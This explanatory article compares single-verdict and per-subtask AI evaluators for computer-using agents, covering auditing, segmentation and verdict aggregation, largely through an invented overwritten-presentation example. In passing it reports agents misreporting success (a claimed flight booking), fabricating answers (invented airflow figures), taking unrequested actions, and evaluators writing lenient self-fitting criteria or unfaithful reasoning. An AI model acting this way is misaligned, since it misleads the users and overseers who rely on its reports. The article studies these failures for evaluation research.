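# Interpretability of Model-Based Evaluators: Why Per-Subtask Diagnoses Are Easier to Audit Than a Single Verdict

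## Automated evaluators and what it means to audit one

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model to carry out a task in software. It clicks, types or runs a command, observes the result and then chooses its next action. A model-based evaluator is another AI model that judges how the agent did. Developers use evaluators to compare agents, train them and diagnose their faults. Evaluators usually return a single verdict of success or failure on the whole attempt. A newer kind divides the attempt into subtasks and states for each what the agent achieved, what went wrong and what it should have done instead. This output contains many more claims, any of which may be false. The argument for this kind is that a person can check each claim against a few screens, whereas checking a single verdict may require going through everything the agent did.

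### Runs, and why people cannot read them all

A *run* is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task: its actions and what it observed after each. Research papers usually call it a "trajectory" or a "trace". For agents that operate a graphical interface, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, write it as a sequence:

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ)

Here s₀ is the screen before the agent acts, a₁ is its first action, s₁ is the screen that follows, and so on for n steps. Many records hold more. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, stores a screenshot for every step, along with the reasoning the agent's model wrote, a description of the action in words, and the line of code that moved the mouse or pressed the keys.

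A run, the record of what happened, can differ from the state the agent leaves behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. The agent succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

Runs in OSWorld-Pro are long, averaging 55 steps and reaching 149. Human annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours per task labelling every step, and the 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours in total. Deciding only whether the agent succeeded is faster, but evaluations also produce many runs. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and elsewhere, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through a test with 40 cybersecurity challenges and ten attempts at each. Each of the 400 runs could use up to 2.5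 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. They conclude that reading everything in a large collection is impractical, and they advise people to read a sample and search the rest with software. When they suspected that agents were refusing parts of the task, they searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but found that models also refuse without using any of the expected words.

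Hand-written rules have a similar weakness when used to judge success. A rule might check that a certain page contains a certain text at the end of the run. It is easy to apply and gives the same answer every time, but each task needs its own rule, and the rule covers only the successes its writer foresaw. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must find a classified advertisement for a Google Pixel phone and post an offer. A rule tied to one advertisement marks a failure if the agent finds a different but equally suitable one. The paper compared the benchmarks' own rules with expert judgements of 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes marked by the rules, but the rules identified only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes.

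A language model can read an unfamiliar instruction and compare it with what happened. Researchers were already using models to grade chatbot answers in 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, applied this practice to agents on websites and phones. Their evaluators needed no task-specific rules, and the better ones matched the reference judgement (a hand-written test or a human's opinion) in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. Model evaluators were also attractive for their low cost, and that appeal has grown. Wang and colleagues estimate that the most expensive model they tried as an evaluator for OSWorld-Pro could label the steps of all 305 tasks for about $250, though its accuracy varied considerably between kinds of label.

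### One verdict for the whole run

The standard evaluator takes the task description t and the run τ and returns a *verdict*, its judgement of success or failure. Zhai and colleagues write this as a function E(t, τ) whose value is 1 or 0. Evaluators of this type differ mainly in how much of the run they give the model.

Pan and colleagues mostly gave their evaluator the instruction, the list of actions and the last screen. This keeps the input short and often suffices, since the last screen tends to show the result, but it fails when the decisive evidence appeared only on an earlier screen. Supplying every screen would include that evidence, but a long run may exceed what the model can take in at once. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compromise called WebJudge. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as the city and rating a restaurant must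 have. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, it receives the key points, the high-scoring screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "Success" or "Failure". WebJudge agreed with human judges about 85% of the time.

A simpler method does at least as well on phones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs with human labels and built a deliberately simple evaluator that looks at 48 screenshots spaced evenly through the run. With the best of five underlying models, it gave the right verdict in 90.9% of runs. Using 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Another evaluator, which first breaks the task into essential states and then looks for each of them in the run, reached at most 83.7%. So dividing a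 task into parts does not by itself produce better verdicts, and any advantage has to come from how the evaluator divides the task and uses the parts.

These designs are still in everyday use. *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents that operate screens, reports WebJudge results on one benchmark. On two others, it reports results from an evaluator that reads the agent's final answer and last five screenshots.

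Single-verdict evaluators persist partly because many users need a single verdict. Leaderboards count successes, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, requires a numerical reward. Mistakes still matter in these uses. According to the same study of phone agents, an evaluator that misjudges 10 to 15% of runs can noticeably reorder a ranking of agents.

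All six methods in the phone study write out some reasoning along with the verdict, but that reasoning is usually not passed on. Pan and colleagues report that they kept only the judgement and discarded the explanation, though they suggest that later work might find a use for it. The developer receives only a column of successes and failures. *GUIDE* objects that such a column gives no information about where or why an agent failed.

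### An example: the overwritten presentation

A small task from the OSWorld-Pro annotation guide illustrates the difference. Using LibreOffice Impress, a free presentation program, the agent must open Presentation.PPT, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks", and save the result as Presentation V2.PPT. The guide splits this task into four *sub-goals*, which are limited objectives that an evaluator can judge separately.

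Suppose the agent opens the file, adds the slide and types the title correctly. It then presses Ctrl+S, the shortcut for an ordinary save, and stops. This overwrites the original Presentation.PPT with the edited version, and no file called Presentation V2.PPT exists. This failure and the two evaluator outputs below are invented for illustration. The guide contains only the task and its division into subtasks.

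| Part of the task | Single-verdict evaluator | Per-subtask evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Open Presentation.PPT | (no output) | Success |
| Add a slide at the end | (no output) | Success |
| Title it "Closing remarks" | (no output) | Success |
| Save as Presentation V2.PPT | (no output) | Fail. The agent pressed Ctrl+S, which saved the changes over Presentation.PPT. It should have chosen "Save As" and entered the new name. |
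| Whole task | Fail | Fail |

Each of the first four rows on the right is a *diagnosis*, the evaluator's statement about one subtask. A *subtask* is a consecutive stretch of steps, or *segment*, and the sub-goal the agent was meant to achieve in it. In *GUIDE*, each diagnosis contains a verdict on the subtask, an analysis of the cause of any failure, and recommendations for what to do differently. *GUIDE* also reports more accurate verdicts than WebJudge.

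Both outputs end in "fail", so they are equally useful for a leaderboard, but the per-subtask diagnosis is more useful to someone who has to repair the agent. The single verdict would also have been "fail" if the agent had crashed halfway, put the slide at the beginning, or failed to find the file, and each of those faults needs a different repair.

### Three questions for an audit

The right-hand column is more useful only if it is true. An *audit* is a check, by a person or an independent procedure, of whether the evaluator's output is correct. It can ask three things:

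1. Is the verdict right?
2. Is the stated cause right?
3. Is the proposed fix right?

An auditor can check the verdict of any evaluator, including one that returns only "fail". In the example, this means looking in the folder or writing a two-line script to do so. Other tasks don't leave such clear evidence, so someone has to go through the run.

People do not always agree on whether a run succeeded, either. When a second expert relabelled some of the runs in AgentRewardBench, the two experts agreed on success in 89.3% of cases, and the annotators in the phone study agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. Some of this disagreement comes from unclear tasks. Suppose the agent had pressed Ctrl+S and then also saved a copy under the new name. The file the user asked for would exist, but the original would still have changed, and the instruction does not specify whether that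 matters. Lù and colleagues had their annotators record unintended side effects separately from success, which at least keeps such cases visible. If an auditor disagrees with an evaluator on one run in ten, the cause may therefore be unclear tasks rather than a bad evaluator.

The stated cause can be wrong even when the verdict is right. If the last diagnosis had been that the agent mistyped the file name in the "Save As" window, "fail" would still be correct. But the agent never opened that window, so a developer who believed the diagnosis would look for a typing fault that does not exist. Pan and colleagues found incorrect reasoning behind about 10% of their evaluators' correct verdicts. They examined only 20 correct verdicts per model, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is rough and is weak evidence of the rate today. A bare "fail" cannot mislead anyone in this way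 because it includes no cause, but that also leaves the auditor with no explanation to correct.

Proposed fixes are the hardest of the three to audit because they are claims about a run that has not happened yet. For example, "Choose Save As and enter the new name" is good advice if the agent starts again with a fresh copy of the presentation. If the agent continues from where it stopped, the advice is incomplete, because the agent would create Presentation V2.PPT as requested but leave the original overwritten. An auditor may notice this by reading the old run closely, but often the only convincing check is to let the agent try the fix.

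All three questions depend on evidence, and the run may not contain enough of it. In the example, the screenshots show the presentation program and perhaps a file name in the title bar, but not the folder. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of agents' records and similarly concluded that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence, and that a claim drawn from one still needs support, a standard to measure it against and a procedure for validating it. An auditor who has only the same screenshots as the evaluator can catch the evaluator misreading them, but needs access to the files to catch what the screenshots leave out.

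### Two meanings of "interpretable"

The full title of the *GUIDE* paper describes its evaluation as interpretable, a word with two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean that a person can inspect and check the evaluator's output, or that people have some insight into the computation inside the model that produced it.

A diagnosis can be correct without showing how the evaluator reached its verdict. Suppose a diagnosis states that the agent pressed Ctrl+S and saved over the original presentation. A developer can confirm this by finding the keystroke in the relevant step and checking the folder, but still won't know why the evaluator failed the run. The model may have traced the keystroke to its consequence, as the diagnosis suggests. It may instead have relied on the old file name in the title bar and generated a plausible explanation afterwards, or it may tend to fail any run that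 ends without a confirmation message. The diagnosis would be the same, and equally true, in all three cases.

Zhai and colleagues require the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict on a subtask. Because the reasoning comes first, it looks like a record of how the model decided, but a readable format cannot establish its *faithfulness*, the degree to which the stated reasons reflect what actually produced the judgement.

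Per-subtask diagnoses promise interpretability in the sense that a developer can check the evaluator's output. This is enough to decide whether an agent saved its work to the wrong file in a particular run. It is less useful for predicting how the evaluator will judge the next thousand runs on software it has not seen before, because an evaluator that makes systematic errors can still be right about every case the developer happens to check.

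## How a run is divided into subtasks

Before an evaluator can diagnose a subtask, someone or something has to decide where the subtask begins and ends and what the agent was meant to achieve in it. Both decisions affect the diagnosis and the verdict. For example, if the user wanted a copy of a presentation under a new name but the evaluator describes the last subtask as "save the presentation", each statement it makes about that subtask can be accurate while the verdict is wrong.

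Evaluators get their subtasks in three ways. A model can cut up the finished run and infer a sub-goal for each piece. People or models can draw up a list of sub-goals beforehand and match the steps to it. Or the evaluator can judge each step separately and do without sub-goals. To compare these methods, it helps to give the overwritten presentation a definite sequence of actions, invented like the rest of that run:

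1. Double-click Presentation.PPT.
2. Click the last slide in the side panel.
3. Click "New Slide".
4. Click the title box.
5. Type "Closing remarks".
6. Press Ctrl+S.

### Cutting up the finished run

Zhai and colleagues use a model that reads the task and the text of the agent's actions, without the screenshots. It returns a series of boundaries,

0 = b₀ < b₁ < … < bₖ = n,

and a short description of the sub-goal for each of the k segments. Segment i runs from action bᵢ₋₁ + 1 to action bᵢ. For the presentation, the boundaries 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 give four segments: opening the file, adding the slide, titling it and saving. The boundaries 0, 1, 5, 6 would be just as legitimate, with the slide and its title in one segment, since nothing in the notation determines how fine the division should be. In practice *GUIDE* produced about 3,300 segments from 932 runs on an e-commerce platform. That is three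 or four per run, each five or six steps long.

This notation puts every action in exactly one segment, which works poorly when an agent alternates between sub-goals. If an agent copies figures one at a time from a spreadsheet to a slide, the model must either split the run into many very short segments or put both sub-goals in one. The model also gets no screenshots, only text, which shows that the agent clicked "New Slide" but not whether a slide appeared. This matters little as long as the model only has to work out what the agent was trying to do.

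The method needs no preparation, so it works on unfamiliar tasks and follows the route the agent actually took. Zhai and colleagues compared it with a baseline that first plans the subtasks from the instruction and then aligns the run with the plan. The baseline judged 94.1% of the shortest runs correctly but only 27.3% of those with 50 to 80 steps, while *GUIDE* stayed above 93% at every length. They attribute the drop to the plan's rigidity, since agents often depart from it. This is good evidence against uncorrected model-written plans, though a carefully edited plan might do better.

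Inferred segments are also specific to a single run. According to *GUITAR* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures of screen-operating agents, this makes it hard to combine failures from different runs and find situations where agents repeatedly fail. A fixed list at least divides every attempt at the same task into the same subtasks.

### A list written in advance

For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues started with each task's goal and the applications it required, then used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to split the goal into sub-goals. They instructed the model to write sub-goals that each had one objective, needed one application, and could only be complete or incomplete, with no partial credit. People then inspected and corrected the drafts. The result is 2,814 sub-goals for 305 tasks, an average of 9.2 per task, ranging from 2 to 27.

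The annotation guide requires that every sub-goal contribute to the user's goal, that no two overlap significantly, and that together they define the goal completely. Sub-goals must also be listed in order of execution, with each depending on the ones before it. Annotators reordered or edited lists that broke this last rule, and skipped the task if that did not work. They also skipped any task whose goal scored less than 5 out of 5 for clarity and safety. These filters produce clean lists, but they also select tasks that divide neatly, so a request such as "tidy up my downloads folder" would probably have been excluded.

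Annotators next match each step to the sub-goal it works towards. In the presentation task, clicking "New Slide" belongs to "Create a slide at the end", and pressing Ctrl+S belongs to "Save the file as Presentation V2.PPT", which remains incomplete. The agent's next step may serve the same sub-goal or the following one. A few steps serve several sub-goals, but 98.3% serve only one. Two people working independently nearly always made the same match, with a Cohen's κ of 0.987 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The best model matched steps almost as well as the people did.

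Steps that serve no sub-goal receive the label "None". This label is useful because agents sometimes take actions unrelated to the task. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest agents in the study, once spent 59 steps on such actions. If runs were divided by boundaries instead, those steps would have to go in some segment and be given a purpose.

The writer of a list of sub-goals doesn't know what the agent will encounter. For instance, a sub-goal may require a menu option that doesn't exist, and annotators marked the sub-goal as infeasible in about 15% of steps. The Universal Verifier, an evaluator presented in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), addresses a related problem. It scores a run against criteria that a model derives from the task. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable, the model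 marks the affected criteria as conditional. The evaluator determines which of them count only after checking what the shop had.

Human correction takes the most work, and some evaluators omit it. The "essential states" evaluator in the phone study by Wang and colleagues uses the sub-goals a model derives from the instruction, without human correction.

### One step at a time

An evaluator that judges single steps doesn't have to infer sub-goals, and the log already marks where each step begins and ends. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing evaluators, divides runs into "spans". A span is one call to a model or a tool, together with everything that came before it. The evaluator writes a critique of the span and then decides whether it contains an error.

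*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) introduces GraceBench, which cuts a video of the run into one clip per action. An evaluator compares each clip with a map of the application that shows the starting state, the target state, the required transitions and the alternative valid routes. The map gives the evaluator a standard for judging each step. Without it, the evaluator has only the task and its own sense of a sensible next action.

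In the presentation task, the evaluator judges six actions, and the first five are correct. It finds the error in the sixth if it compares Ctrl+S with the instruction and notices the new file name. If the agent had stopped after typing the title, all five of its actions would have been correct, but the task would still have failed. Judging each action separately would miss this failure because an omission does not belong to any step. GraceBench can detect it because its map shows which required transitions are missing.

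| Actions | Sub-goal inferred afterwards | Sub-goal from a fixed list | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the presentation | Open Presentation.PPT | One judgement |
| 2–3 | Add a slide at the end | Create a slide at the end | Two judgements |
| 4–5 | Title the slide | Change the title to "Closing remarks" | Two judgements |
| 6 | Save the presentation | Save the file as Presentation V2.PPT | One judgement |

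The inferred sub-goals in the table are one plausible output. Only the last row contains a difference that could change the verdict.

### Errors that cross a boundary

The crudest way to divide a long run is to cut it after a fixed number of steps. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that this can separate an action from the observation that follows it. The evaluator then sees a command without its result, and may invent the result or penalise the agent because the result is missing. The paper's method cuts at the earliest safe point, or at a maximum length if no safe point comes sooner. It also passes a memory of earlier pieces to later ones.

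Even a sensible boundary can separate an error from its consequences. Suppose the agent had opened an outdated copy of the presentation from another folder. It could then add the slide, type the title and save under the right name without making another mistake. An evaluator given only the last segment would judge the save correct or, if it detected the wrong contents, might attribute the error to the save.

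*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of accommodation for the price of two nights. Later steps checked the budget and corrected the food and activity costs, but the accommodation figure stayed wrong. If "check the budget" were a subtask, it would contain the faulty check but not the original misreading.

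Their collection contains 1,140 failed runs in which people marked the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. This error came a median of 48 recorded steps before the end of the run, and more than 100 steps before it in 28.4% of runs. These figures overstate how far back an evaluator must look, because they are measured from the end of the run rather than from the first visible symptom. What counts as a step also varies between logs. Still, *GUIDE*'s segments are five or six steps long, so causes and symptoms probably fall in different segments in most runs.

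The remedy is to let the evaluator look across segments when it assigns blame. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), another system for finding critical errors, prompts the model to consider the entire run and, if the agent repeats a flawed strategy, to blame the step that introduced it. Zhang and colleagues use segments mainly for searching. A model summarises each segment, with some overlap from the previous one, and proposes suspicious steps. The system then retrieves the original text of those steps and compares them with one another and with earlier instructions.

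An evaluator that does look back can make the opposite mistake and penalize the agent several times for one error. Rosset and colleagues gave an agent the task of finding the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. Their evaluator deducts points for choosing the wrong person but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given what the agent believed.

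### Requirements that no sub-goal covers

A segment consists of steps the agent took, so a requirement it never attempted has no segment. This is common, as agents left 23.1% of the sub-goals in OSWorld-Pro's annotated runs unattempted. A fixed list still shows these as unfinished items. When a run is segmented afterwards, every segment can be a success while a quarter of the task is missing, and the gap appears only when someone compares the segments with the original instruction. *GUIDE* makes this comparison in its final stage, where the original task takes priority over the inferred descriptions. The evaluator in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) first writes a "task contract" and freezes it, then checks the run against it in a second pass, where it can mark an item as "omitted".

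Fixed lists have gaps too. OSWorld-Pro's rule that the sub-goals must define the goal completely covers what the user asked for, but not what the user expects without saying so. In the presentation task, none of the four sub-goals concerns the original file, so an agent could complete all four even if it overwrote that file before saving the required copy.

Adding a fifth sub-goal, "leave Presentation.PPT unchanged", would cover this case, but not one where the agent deletes another file or changes the program's settings. Rosset and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way a task might go wrong, so they add a separate pass that looks for unrequested side effects. In one of their examples, the user wanted to compare the shipping costs of a car part at two shops, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart, which no criterion written from that request would have mentioned.

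Writing longer lists to guard against gaps creates other errors. Rosset and colleagues found that models often invent requirements. When the task was to find a concert and then songs by its performers, a model added criteria for ticket information and links that the user hadn't requested. The agent failed with 5 points out of 9, but under the corrected list it passed with 5 out of 6.

### Sub-goals inferred from what the agent did

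The overwritten file shows why it matters where a sub-goal comes from. If a sub-goal perfectly matches what the agent did, the agent cannot fail it. A model that reads "Press Ctrl+S" at the end of a run may well describe the segment as "save the presentation". That description is accurate, and the agent did save the presentation, so the subtask counts as a success. The other three subtasks also count as successes, so the failed run is divided into four successful parts.

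*GUIDE*'s segmentation model receives the task as input, so it could avoid this outcome by writing "save as Presentation V2.PPT" instead. But its job is to describe segments of the run, and the format allows either wording.

Rosset and colleagues had the same problem in early versions of their evaluator, in which a single model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run. The model wrote criteria that suited what the agent had done, or lenient ones that the agent was sure to meet. They solved this by having the model write the criteria from the task alone. *GUIDE* also separates segmentation from diagnosis, but the model that writes its sub-goals has already read the agent's actions.

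Some agents write their own sub-goals, which an evaluator could use to divide the run. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of models in which a planner sets the sub-goals and an actor carries them out. Each sub-goal defines a segment, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess at boundaries or intentions. However, the planner's sub-goal may not match what the user wants. If the planner writes "save the presentation", the actor can follow it faithfully and still overwrite a file the user wanted to keep.

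An actor can follow a sub-goal without understanding the situation. Li and colleagues had both models report the state of simple grid puzzles and compared the reports. In 82.9% of the runs where the actor pursued every sub-goal it received, the reports disagreed about the facts at least once. An evaluator that checked only whether the actor pursued its sub-goals would have missed these disagreements.

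*GUIDE*'s final stage can catch a badly inferred sub-goal if it compares "save the presentation" with the instruction and identifies the missing file name. A person can make the same comparison by reading the sub-goals next to the instruction before reading any diagnoses. This takes less than a minute for four sub-goals and is probably the most valuable step in the audit.

### How good are *GUIDE*'s segments?

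Zhai and colleagues used another model to score each of their segments from 1 (unusable) to 5 (highly usable), based on whether the steps formed a coherent unit with natural boundaries and whether the description matched the agent's actions. Of the roughly 3,300 segments from the e-commerce runs, 96.9% scored 5 and 2.5% scored 4. The remaining 0.6%, about 20 segments, were problematic.

To check the scoring model, they gave 200 segments to one human annotator, who labelled each as usable or problematic. The person and the model agreed with κ = 0.89. The measure is

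κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. The correction matters here because two raters who call almost everything usable will agree almost all the time without any skill.

A κ of 0.89 would be unlikely if the 200 segments were a random sample. The model rejected 0.6% of segments as problematic, so a random sample would contain about one of them. If both raters reject only one segment in common, κ is 1 when they agree on all the others and at most about 0.66 when they disagree on any. A κ of 0.89 requires at least four segments that both reject, and only about 3% of random samples would contain four or more that the model rejected.

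The most likely explanation is that the sample deliberately included extra low-scoring segments, but Zhai and colleagues write only that they "sampled 200 subtasks". Including extra low-scoring segments is a reasonable way to test whether a person agrees with the model's complaints, but it is much less informative about bad segments that the model passed, and the 99.4% depends on those. If the annotator had found one bad segment among about 195 that the model had passed, the same rate would imply about 17 more in the full set, nearly doubling the total. *How GUI Agents Fail* describes its sampling more clearly. Human experts checked a 10% sample of its step labels, without seeing those labels, under a stratified sampling plan registered in advance.

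A larger difficulty is that the scores measure whether each description matches the agent's behaviour, not whether the sub-goals cover the task. The segment in which the agent presses Ctrl+S, described as "save the presentation", would deserve a 5 because it is coherent, has natural boundaries and matches the action. So the 99.4% is good evidence that *GUIDE* rarely divides a run in unnatural places or misdescribes what the agent did, at least on these e-commerce tasks. To check whether the sub-goals are the right ones, a rater would have to compare them with the user's instruction, as OSWorld-Pro's annotators did.

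## How subtask diagnoses are written and combined into a verdict

After dividing a run into segments, an evaluator has to judge each one and then combine those judgements into one verdict on the task. *GUIDE* uses separate model calls for these two jobs. The calls receive different evidence, so they can catch different mistakes.

### The three parts of a diagnosis

For segment i, Zhai and colleagues define the diagnosis as a triple:

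Dᵢ = (vᵢ, eᵢ, cᵢ)

Here v is the verdict on the subtask, which can be success, partial or fail. "Partial" means the agent completed only part of the subtask or left errors in it, such as a slide titled "Closing remark" instead of "Closing remarks". The error analysis e explains in ordinary language what caused any failure or shortcoming, and c is a set of recommendations tied to particular steps. For the last subtask of the overwritten presentation, v is "fail", e is the explanation about Ctrl+S, and c is the advice to use "Save As" at step 6.

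A model that reads both images and text writes the diagnosis. For each segment it receives:

- the sub-goal of that segment;
- the list of all the sub-goals in the run;
- the actions in the segment;
- the screenshots from just before the first of these actions to just after the last;
- a screenshot of the final state, presumably that of the whole run, since the model already has the segment's own last screen.

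The list of sub-goals tells the model which parts of the work belong to other subtasks, so that it does not judge them twice.

Splitting a run into segments makes each input much shorter but slightly increases the total number of screenshots. A segment of m actions comes with m + 2 screenshots, so a run of n actions in k segments requires n + 2k. For example, if a run has 60 actions in six equal segments, each call receives 12 screenshots instead of the 61 in the run, but the six calls together receive 72.

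As Zhai and colleagues describe the inputs, no single model call receives both the user's original instruction and the screenshots. The diagnosing model doesn't receive the instruction, so it cannot detect that a sub-goal such as "save the presentation" leaves out the new file name. In the final stage, another model receives the instruction and the reasoning and problematic steps from every diagnosis, but no screenshots. It can catch the overwritten file only if a diagnosis mentions that the agent used an ordinary save. A diagnosis that reads "the agent saved the file successfully" leaves out that evidence.

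### Reasoning before the verdict

*GUIDE* requires the diagnosis in JSON, a text format with named fields. The model must write its reasoning before its verdict, and must list every problematic step with a cause and a suggested fix. The order matters because each word a language model writes can depend only on the text before it, so the verdict can draw on what the model has written about the screens only if that reasoning comes first.

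Other evaluators impose a similar order. *StructAgent* (2026), a system that checks a computer-using agent while it works, includes a prompt for finding the root cause when the agent gets stuck. The prompt fixes the order of the fields, starting with a summary of at most two sentences on what the agent did and what the current state shows. A separate prompt for checking milestones tells the model to treat a milestone as unverified unless it can quote current evidence that every constraint holds. This rule would catch the overwritten presentation as long as the milestone included the new file name, because no screen would show that name.

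These formats can make a model write an analysis but don't ensure that it is correct. A model that misreads a dialog box can write its misreading in the reasoning field and then logically derive a wrong verdict from it.

### Dividing the evaluation by criterion or by call

An evaluator can also divide its work by type of fault instead of by stretches of time. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a separate evaluator for each type. Each one reads the whole run after software has removed duplicated messages. One judges the plan, and its prompt forbids any mention of how the agent carried it out. Others judge whether the agent followed the plan, chose suitable tools, called them correctly, reasoned consistently or wasted steps. Each gives a score from 0 to 3 and must cite the identifier of every span where it finds a fault.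 The answer template puts the criteria first, then the supporting evidence, then the score.

Six specialised evaluators were tested on 59 runs by a research agent, in which experts had marked 281 errors. Together, they identified 267 of the errors (95%) and cited the right span for 241 (86%). A single general evaluator, given the same description of how the agent works, identified 154 and located 138, but it had only one chance to notice each error, while the specialised evaluators had six between them. The specialised evaluators also flagged many things the experts had not marked, some of which were real errors. Depending on the evaluator, between 37% and 88% of its detections matched the experts' labels.

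The six evaluators rarely agree, which Jia and colleagues interpret as evidence that the evaluators detect different faults. Random errors would also produce low agreement, but repeated runs of the same evaluator gave fairly consistent scores, so randomness probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that follows the structure of the log instead, judging each call to a model or a tool separately. A model call gets scores from 1 to 5 for following instructions and for sound reasoning, and a tool call gets a score for how far it fulfilled its purpose. Each score comes with a written rationale, and the call passes if the score reaches a set threshold. The framework also scores the agent as a whole on how efficiently it followed its plan, whether its tool calls covered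 the goal, whether it repeated calls needlessly, and whether its answer was complete.

An example shows why it helps to judge both single calls and the whole agent. An agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video, but failed and made them up. Human annotators identified four problems in the run. Both levels of judgement caught the invented answer. Only the judgements of single calls caught some malformed tool arguments, and only the scores for the whole agent caught the poor search and the wasteful repetition.

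The log of the same run also shows how little an evaluator may learn from a single call. The evaluator gave the agent's final call 2 out of 5 for reasoning, yet its rationale describes the invented figures as correct. The answer was in the requested format, and its wording contained no sign that the agent had never found the figures.

### If every subtask must pass

The simplest way to combine subtask verdicts is to fail the run if any subtask fails. Madvil and colleagues use this rule by default: a failed call fails the part of the run that contains it, and so on up to the whole run. The rule is easy to understand and audit, since every failed run has at least one failed part. But false alarms add up, because a single mistaken failure is enough to fail the whole run.

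Suppose an agent has done everything right, and the evaluator raises a false alarm on each subtask with probability f. If the errors are independent, the run passes with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, where k is the number of subtasks. With six subtasks and a false-alarm rate of 5%,

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 1 − 0.735 = 0.265,

so the rule wrongly fails about 26% of good runs. With nine subtasks, roughly the average in OSWorld-Pro, it wrongly fails 37%, and with 27, the maximum there, 75%. To keep the figure below 5% with six subtasks, the evaluator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.85% on each.

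Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An evaluator that misunderstands how a program confirms a save may make the same mistake in several subtasks of one run, so the false alarms fall on fewer runs. The rule wrongly fails only 5% of good runs if false alarms always occur together and 30% if they never do, so the independent case is close to the worst one.

Zhai and colleagues tried the strict rule, which also counts "partial" as a failure, on their 932 e-commerce runs. It failed 106 of the 345 runs that people had labelled successful, so its recall, the share of successful runs it passed, was 69.28%. When a language model read the diagnoses and gave the final verdict instead, it failed 22 of the 345.

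These runs average about 3.5 subtasks. If the successful ones do too and the errors are independent, a recall of 69.28% means that the evaluator gave about 10% of their subtasks a verdict other than success. Many of these verdicts may have been correct. For example, an agent might add a slide in the wrong place and later move it to the end. The subtask "add a slide at the end" would have failed on the first attempt, but the user would still get the right presentation. Zhai and colleagues attribute the low recall to runs like this, in which the agent recovers from an intermediate failure.

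Madvil and colleagues offer several alternatives to the strict rule. A developer can fail a run only when the share of failed parts exceeds a threshold, count only certain kinds of calls, or, when calls are backups for one another, fail the run only if all of them fail. Tolerating one failure in six subtasks would reduce the wrongly failed runs in the calculation above from 26% to about 3%. But a run with one serious failure, such as saving to the wrong file, would then pass 77% of the time even if the evaluator correctly detected it. The run would fail only if one of the other five subtasks triggered a false alarm.

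These rules all count failures equally. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that future rules take severity and relevance to the outcome into account. A formatting slip in one call, for example, is worth recording because it may recur across many runs, but it should not cause a run to fail if it did not affect the result.

The strict rule can also produce the right verdict by accident. If the evaluator overlooks the only real fault in a run of six subtasks, it still has a 23% chance of raising a false alarm on one of the other five. The failing verdict is then correct, but the only diagnosis a developer sees is false. If accuracy is measured only on the final verdict, this counts as a success for the evaluator.

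### If every subtask passes but the task fails

In the opposite case, every subtask looks fine but the result is still wrong. This is rare on this platform, at roughly 2% of the 587 failed runs in *GUIDE*'s data. Under the strict rule, a run passes only if the evaluator has marked every subtask a success. About 250 of the 932 runs passed, and people had labelled 11 of these as failures. Some of the 11 probably contain a failed subtask that the evaluator missed, but in others every subtask may really have succeeded.

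An agent can fail to deliver what the user asked for by leaving out a requirement or doing something unrequested, as earlier examples showed. Zhai and colleagues add that small errors can accumulate until the agent misses the overall goal. Obstacles outside the agent's control can also cause failure. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that makes no mistakes and finds the right product, but can't add it to the cart because the site requires a login.

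Their evaluator handles this by reporting two results. A process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. A separate yes-or-no outcome records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The agent at the login wall gets the full process score and a failed outcome. If the four sub-goals of the presentation task carried equal points, the agent that overwrote the file would get 0.75 and a failed outcome. Keeping the results separate avoids deciding how many successful subtasks make up for one failure. Unrequested side effects reduce the process score according to how serious they are, but they almost always make the outcome a failure.

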